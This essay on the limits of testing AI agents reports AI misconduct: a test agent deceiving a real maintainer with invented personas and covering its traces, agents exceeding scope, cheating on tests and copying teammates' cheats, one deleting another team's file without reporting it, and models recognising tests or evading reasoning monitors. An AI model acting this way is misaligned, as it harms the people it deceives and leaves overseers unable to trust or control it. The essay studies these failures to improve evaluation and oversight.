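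Both methods need a version of the model that fails more often but in the same way. Researchers know how to make one for refusals, but it is less clear what to remove or amplify for an agent that wrongly deletes a file during an ordinary task. If the altered model never makes the real agent's mistake, the estimate will probably be too low. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, or at least to its token scores. PocketOS reached Claude through Cursor, so it could not have used either method.

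### Repeated tests and reworded ones

All of these calculations assume that the test is a fair sample of future use. The 3/n bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and test runs often aren't. Suppose a developer reaches 3,000 runs by trying 30 tasks 100 times each. If the agent fails reliably in certain situations and never in others, 3,000 clean runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, one for each task. The bound is then about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the 0.1% the developer would report.

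Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes of task. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly in the standard wording, and this share ranged from 8% to 82% across models. The standard wording was not systematically easier or harder for the models, but a pass on that wording alone was weaker evidence than it appeared.

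*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across a family's variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

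Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The percentages do not carry over to agents, because the tests used single questions and most of the errors were in visual perception. The same arithmetic still applies to agents, and its effect is larger because a prohibition has to hold on every run. If runs are independent, an agent that complies 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of breaking the prohibition at least once in 1,000 runs.

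Yue's test inbox did not resemble real use. If compaction removed her instruction, as she believed, even a million clean runs on an inbox too small to trigger compaction would have given her no evidence about this failure.

### Someone who waits for the test to end

A clean record gives even less assurance when someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker can choose an input that is likely to trigger it, or keep repeating one that rarely does. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent tries give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

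Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit for a more patient attacker. This attacker can alter what the agent reads, for example the responses of its tools, and can see when the evaluator has approved the agent. The attacker does nothing until then, so the agent's behaviour during the test is exactly that of an agent under no attack. Singh compares this to the devices that carmakers used to reduce emissions only during official tests. If nobody inspects the agent after approval, the expected number of extra violations over the next $H$ tasks is at least

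$$H\,(v - p_{\text{clean}})(1-\gamma)$$

where $v$ is the violation rate under attack, $p_{\text{clean}}$ the rate without one, and $1-\gamma$ the chance that the evaluator approves an agent that is not under attack. With 100 tasks, an attack that works half the time, no violations otherwise and a 95% chance of approval, that comes to 47.5 violations. The number of test runs does not appear in the formula, so a longer or stricter test helps only if it makes the evaluator less willing to approve good agents.

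Singh tested this on the simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The agent passed its assessment in all 48 trials. Singh then ran the same four tasks from each starting point, with and without the attack. With the attack, 96 of 192 tasks ended in a security violation, compared with none of 191 without it (one more timed out). In a separate experiment, the attacker was a language model that could not see the approval and received only unreliable hints about whether the test was still running, but it still inferred roughly when the test had ended. The average probability it gave that approval had already happened was 7% during assessment and 74% afterwards.

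An evaluator can avoid false approvals by approving nothing, and one of Singh's own procedures did this by accident. In an in-house simulation called FleetSecGym, it examined possible attack mechanisms and was supposed to certify the harmless ones as having a low violation rate. It never gave a false assurance, but it also issued no certificates and left 472,650 of 496,000 decisions unresolved. A certificate required at least 23 trials of a candidate, and the procedure moved on after at most 13. A report that listed only false assurances would have made this result look perfect. Readers of such a report also need to know how often the procedure approves a system that deserves it.

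Singh's result depends on inspection ending once the agent is approved, and continued monitoring changes the outcome. In another AgentDojo experiment, a monitor tracked violations during use and permanently shut the agent down once the evidence passed a threshold. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Over 24 tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the monitor raised no false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from stopping early, since the monitored agents carried out about 12 tasks on average instead of 24. The monitor also reacts only to violations that have already happened. If the violation is the deletion of a live database, the first one may do all the damage, and Singh notes that detecting a violation afterwards cannot replace a trusted constraint on the action.

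## Behaviour outside the conditions tested: the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Singh's attacker made an agent behave well until its assessment was over. Even without an attacker, an agent's good record can stop predicting its behaviour when someone gives it a harder task, a new tool or other agents to work with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this in July 2026. It routinely gave models internet access when testing their hacking skills, and it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations. Then agents running two newer models used that access against real people and organisations.

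### Four days in July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. The agents worked on virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems, but they could reach the open internet because AISI wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

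On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122, partly with automated scanning and partly by hand, and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. These took place in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. The agent may have picked the project by mistake. It appeared to believe, wrongly, that the project was connected to its task, according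 to the part of AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

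### Nine runs, one run and none

AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine of the ten runs in which the actions occurred must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and Sol made 35. The other five models made the remaining 44 and took none of the 19 actions. The passages of the technical report that Willison quotes give the same dates and the same totals of 122 attempts and 19 actions.

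| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

By the formula for clean runs, 44 of them are still compatible with a violation in about one run in fifteen, and that figure pools all five models. If the runs were split about equally, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 28%. The absence of violations is therefore very little help in choosing among the five models.

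The bounds also assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used these. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, and a Mythos 5 agent that found nothing left by earlier agents might have a rate well below 21%.

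The reviewers may have missed prohibited actions in the runs they judged clean. In a separate analysis of cheating in its tests, from the same month, AISI used a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of agent tests, saying that its figures represent what its tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

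### The rule that nobody wrote

According to AISI, the agents did all this to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI had given no specific instruction against using the internet in this way or manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) needed one. The test therefore relied on an assumption about these models that came from experience with earlier ones.

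In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went outside that scope. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring raised the alert afterwards, and a monitor built for the test might have blocked the actions earlier.

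AISI gives two caveats about the incident. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the public could not have bought these models in this configuration. It also cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, and the evidence so far is mixed.

So the incident does not show that agents do this in ordinary use. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." An agent that sorts an office's invoices has its filters on and no instruction to break into anything. Two hacking challenges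 are not a sample of such work, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an invoice agent would write to strangers, or to show that it never would.

The 122 runs also don't show that alignment training made the missing rule unnecessary. Most stayed within scope without the rule, which is some evidence for the training, but ten did not. AISI had no comparison runs with the rule in place, so it is unclear whether the rule would have prevented those ten. Its July analysis of cheating gives some reason to doubt it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. An explicit rule would probably have made the behaviour rarer but, like PocketOS's rules,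 would not have made it impossible.

Experts disagree about how much can be inferred about the models from the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour across several developers suggests a stubborn problem, since the companies have huge incentives to get rid of it and still have not. Mitchell worries that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Both can be right, because people decided to connect the agents to the internet and remove the filters, but did not choose the deception, which AISI did not expect. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different technical causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

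AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access to these tests, and says in its report that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Assurance would then rest on the software around the model instead of the model itself. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after an incident will not be enough by itself.

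### One model, two very different rates

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. At that rate, Sol would have done so in about 17 of its 35 runs for AISI, but it did so in one.

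The tests differed in how easy the forbidden route was to reach. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second "flag", the piece of text that counts as a solution, in the software surrounding the test. An agent stuck on the real problem could take that flag instead. In AISI's test, the shortcuts involved strangers on the internet and took far more work. Sol's rate of exceeding its scope depends on the set of tasks, so neither 48% nor 3% is a general rate.

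The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's test, a large improvement, and OpenAI calls it the company's most aligned model. The score is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on other tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its September system card for the model that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show about its behaviour elsewhere.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a wider comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often agents running 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage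 that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Scores differ greatly between models, and the developer's name is a poor guide to them, since two newer Google models scored 8.0% and 18.6%. But each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. For a customer whose work resembled that one scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes it harder for customers to tell which scenario is closest to their own work.

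The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a quotation about settings where the stakes are higher. The inference is reasonable for a model that cheats often. But good behaviour on low-stakes tasks doesn't show that a model will behave well when the stakes are higher, because it may never have faced a task where the prohibited action was the only way to succeed.

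### Agents that can see each other's work

An agent's surroundings can change even when the test scenarios stay the same. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what an agent could see of its teammates' work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it used either prohibited method to make the faulty test pass.

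Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, keeping the same model and the same rule against cheating. Each team shared a file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. 94% of agents cheated when the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

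Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves. In these teams an agent could see a cheat only if a teammate had written one, which was presumably more common on problems that were easy to cheat on. The teams' instructions also had an extra sentence explaining that the check accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated before they had seen anyone else do so. A developer could easily add such a sentence without thinking it was relevant to safety.

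Vaid separated these influences by planting the file's contents. With the explanatory sentence present either way, adding a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them but left them in the file, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

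Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but that result is still compatible with a true copying rate of up to 3.5%. The ranking of the models may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These percentages apply to programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Even under those conditions, cheating varied by problem. In simulated networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, against 2% of the rest, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, a developer who tests an agent alone and then deploys it in a team has not tested it under the conditions in which it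 will work, even if its model and instructions stay the same. AISI's agents were not meant to be a team, but some of them found what others had left behind.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if a tester copies every other condition of real use, the agent is still in a test, and models sometimes notice. Testers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it when a model's written reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary of its main findings in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

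Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of its test runs. The violation rate that the tester measures is then a mixture:

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

The violation rate when the model does not recognise a test is usually the one that matters in real use. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, only the unrecognised runs help estimate that rate. Three thousand clean runs would normally bound the violation rate at 0.1%. If the model recognised the test in 90% of them, only 300 runs count and the bound rises to 1%. At 99% recognition, 30 runs count and the bound is 9.5%. If the model always recognised the test, no number of clean runs would bound the rate.

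Nobody knows the value of $a$ for a given test. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives too low a figure if the model can also notice a test without mentioning it, which Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already did. A model may also notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To find out whether noticing makes a difference, a tester would have to compare results from more and less realistic versions of the same task.

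A test can also overstate the danger. If AISI's agent believed that the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it may have deceived him more readily than it would have deceived someone it believed was real. A model might also hide an ability during a test, so poor performance would not prove that it lacks the ability.

Critics have raised the same problem about GPT-6 Astra's score of 0%. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions that result because of evaluation awareness, and its author cannot rule out that the model is only pretending to be aligned. This is a reason to doubt the score, but it does not show that the model is pretending. Mowshowitz goes further on GPT-6.2. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so takes the similar scores as a sign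 of decline. Steady scores could equally come from steady behaviour, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Developers can also monitor models after release, under real conditions. OpenAI looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This works only if the monitor notices the behaviour, and the November card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

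## Claims that a model lacks an ability: inability arguments in safety cases

AISI's agents had the skill to deceive strangers, so any assurance about them had to be about what they would choose to do. A developer can give a stronger assurance if the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, because nobody then needs to estimate how often it would try.

### From a top claim to evidence

Developers make this kind of claim in a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying them to AI. The standard definition asks for evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one use does not cover another. Engineers should keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

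A safety case begins with one broad claim, for example that releasing a model will not lead to attacks on hospitals. No test can check that directly, so the developer splits it into narrower claims and keeps splitting them until a test result or an inspection can support each one. At every split, the developer also has to argue that the narrower claims together establish the broader one. If the narrower claims cover stolen passwords and software flaws, the developer has to explain why an attacker has no third way in. A developer can easily leave this argument out, because each piece of evidence may look convincing by itself.

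### The 2024 template for cyber risk

The form that developers now use for AI dates largely from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability argument that listed dangerous abilities and called for evidence that the system had none of them. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, worked out a version for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

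Suppose a developer uses the template to argue that its model cannot help an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network. The argument has four steps:

| Step | In the hospital example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | An unskilled person uses the model to shut down a hospital's network | The list omits another harm, such as a skilled gang attacking more hospitals |
| Choose proxy tasks | The model must break into practice networks that resemble a hospital's | Real attackers use a route that the practice networks lack |
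| Try hard to draw out the ability | Testers give the model good tools, expert prompts and many tries | The testers do too little, or the model underperforms |
| Compare the scores with a threshold | The model must break into fewer than two of 30 networks | The threshold is too high, or there are too few tests |

The proxy tasks stand in for an attack that nobody could safely or legally test. A model able to shut down a real hospital should also be able to break into the practice networks, so a model that can't break into them shouldn't be able to shut down a hospital. This inference holds only if the practice networks are no harder to break into than the real ones. If the testers gave them excellent defences, a model could fail the test and still be able to break into a hospital with an old, unpatched server. A model that passes may still be unable to shut down a hospital, but the developer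 can no longer use this test to argue that it lacks the ability, and has to rely on safeguards instead.

The threshold needs its own justification. By the formula for clean runs, a model that fails on all 30 networks, with one attempt at each, could still succeed about one time in ten. A criminal who can target hundreds of hospitals would accept a much lower success rate. A low average can also hide one type of network that the model breaks into every time.

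Of the two 2024 papers, the template is a proof of concept, and the earlier sketch does not claim that a safety case of that form would be sufficient, even for near-future systems.

### What failures at each stage add up to

A real attacker can try many times, and may not have to start over each time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters by putting an upper limit on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous multi-stage task within a given number of attempts, when the only evidence is that it failed every test of every stage.

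Testers get such evidence with a method that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. They divide the task into stages and run the agent a few times from the start of each one, with the earlier stages already complete. If they ran only the whole task, an agent that always got stuck at the first stage would give them no information about the later stages.

For an attack on a hospital, the four stages might be to get into one computer, gain an administrator's rights, reach the backups, and lock everything. Suppose the defenders notice every failed attempt and throw the intruder out completely. The intruder then needs four successes in a row. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing stage $i$ in one attempt, $k$ is the number of stages and $B$ is the number of attempts, the limit is

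$$P(\text{completion}) \le (B-k+1)\; p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$$

A run of $k$ consecutive successes can end at $B-k+1$ different points, and each such run has probability at most $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

Suppose the intruder keeps whatever it has gained, such as a stolen password, and a failure uses up only one attempt. The successes no longer have to be consecutive, so the first factor becomes $\binom{B}{k}$, the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $B$. With four stages and 100 attempts, the factor is 97 if every failure resets the attack and 3,921,225 if none does. This limit is loose when the probabilities are not very small, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the risk exactly instead.

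They used this to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing a task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The data came from tests by Phuong and colleagues of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. Each model had failed all ten tries at each of four stages of a task called "Implement paper". An attempt is one try at one stage. If every failure resets the task, the limit is 185 attempts, which the researchers established with a computer-assisted proof (the simple formula gives 169). If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is ten.

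The difference is larger than it appears from those two numbers. At that confidence level, forty failures cannot rule out an agent that passes each stage 8.8% of the time. Given 185 attempts, such an agent completes the task about 1% of the time if each failure sends it back to the first stage, but more than 99.9% of the time if it keeps its progress.

AI agents often keep their progress in files and notes, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier ones had set up. A developer can make the agent start over after each failure by wiping its workspace and cancelling its credentials. To show that a four-stage task has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completion within a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures reset the task, but about 16 million if they do not. Many real tasks fall between these two cases because progress is saved only at certain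 points. For those tasks, testers should spend nearly all their runs on the longest stretches without a save point, since an agent with enough attempts will almost certainly get through the short ones.

#### Testing the stages or only the outcome

Testing an agent by stages appears to require far fewer runs than testing it on the whole task. If an agent fails all 40 runs of a whole task, it may still succeed in up to 8.8% of runs. If it fails ten runs at each of four stages, the corresponding limit for the whole task is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 0.006%. Establishing the same limit by running the whole task would take about 61,000 runs without a success.

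Testing stages separately and multiplying the success rates works only if the agent's chance of passing each stage, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt, is no higher than it was in the tests. Suppose an agent happens to find a good approach in 8% of its attacks and then passes all four stages, but otherwise fails every stage. Tests of any single stage would show a success rate of 8%, and multiplying the four rates would give 0.004% for the whole attack, when the true figure is 8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage example of this kind, and cite earlier work on software reliability showing that stage tests have no advantage over whole-task tests if the results can depend on one another in any way.

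This assumption seems doubtful for a language model. A model that understands a hospital's unusual software will probably do better at all four stages, and an agent that reads the error message from a failed attempt may do better on the next one. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a stage or find another route, and that the situations the testers prepared are no harder than those it would reach on its own. The tests do not check any of these assumptions. In a 2024 study, Højmark and colleagues reported that estimates calculated from separate stages can be lower than an agent's actual success rate on the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the assumptions beside their results and name "misuse as unconditional safety claims" as the main risk of their own method.

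### Other routes and later models

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of inability if the model was not doing its best, and even a thorough test can measure the wrong skill. The PocketOS agent deleted the database using a working key it found in a file, without breaking through any security. A test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could break into a cloud provider would have missed this. Tests on practice networks with no people on them would not have shown that Mythos 5 could invent several people to put pressure on a real maintainer, as it did. Developers can add such routes to the tests once they know about them, but an inability argument needs the tests to cover every route before anyone has been harmed.

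Inability claims also go out of date, and recently they have done so quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which means the best score had doubled about every three months on average. The index measures ordinary work, so no one would use it to argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. But the claim that agents fail at nearly all such projects was correct in October 2025 and badly wrong a year later. Anthropic also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a customer could have roughly doubled the score by changing one setting to switch from Opus 5.5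 to Fable 5.2.

In hacking, the 2024 argument no longer works for some of the leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of whether models can automate research. Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the results to show any limit to their ability.

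### How developers use safety cases now

As inability arguments fail, developers have kept safety cases but changed the arguments in them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

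By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the protections at each stage. Researchers keep new models in closed-off environments, then test their alignment and monitor them closely while staff use them, and add protection against misuse when the public gets access. These precautions are for a model that could do harm, so the arguments depend more on whether the monitoring and barriers work than on what the model is unable to do.

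Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument of this kind. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, some of which split into sub-claims. Only the first, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is chiefly about ability. Others concern how likely a model is to have harmful tendencies and how likely safeguards are to catch them. Claim 7 is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, which is also the assumption at the first step of the hospital example. The report then lists limitations that a customer could not learn from a benchmark score, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

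### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has also published claims that its models cannot yet automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Its February report rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research as "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed this claim and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

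The question was harder in the August report because the models were closer to the threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

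In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly describes 1.97, but a reader would take it to mean well below 2, and nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR estimated that the pace in October was about twice the earlier pace, and Brinsa reports that neither 1.3 nor three times would have surprised the team. On 10 November, less than three months after publishing its Risk Report, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what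 it expected from future models.

Safety cases are still worth writing because outsiders can check their arguments. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had named the survey as its evidence, and it could question the August claim because that claim had a date, a list of models and a stated threshold. If Anthropic had published only a benchmark score, METR could have rerun the benchmark, but it would have had no stated conclusion to check against the score. A dated argument also helps customers who cannot test anything themselves. If the argument covers the models of 15 July and a customer is using one from October, the customer knows that it no longer applies.

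This defence depends on someone outside the company being able to see the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data, though Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, the public can read METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

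The terms of a review also affect how strong its evidence is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the August report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A favourable review is still weaker evidence when the company holds a veto, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. OpenAI began a different arrangement in November 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

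## Proofs about a network and its surroundings: ACAS Xu and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A safety case is stronger if one of its claims rests on a proof instead of a test record. Researchers can formally verify some neural networks, and the proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

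### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network gives advice for every possible combination of distance, angle and speed, and its advice could be faulty for combinations that weren't tested.

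Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder ($\rho$), the direction to it ($\theta$), its heading relative to the aircraft's own ($\psi$), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers with 300 units in total, and it outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

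Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of a prototype of these networks. According to one of them, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, this becomes:

$$\left.\begin{aligned}1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10\\ v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\end{aligned}\;\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} > \min_i s_i$$

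Their program proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours of computing.

The proof covers only the network's advice. It rules out a false all-clear but does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. At these speeds the aircraft would close the gap in less than a second, and the strongest advice available is a turn of three degrees per second. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of where collisions cannot occur.

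Other properties did not hold, or the program could not determine whether they did. One concerned an intruder with a large vertical separation when the previous advice was "weak left". The network should then either repeat that advice or give the all-clear, but the program found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

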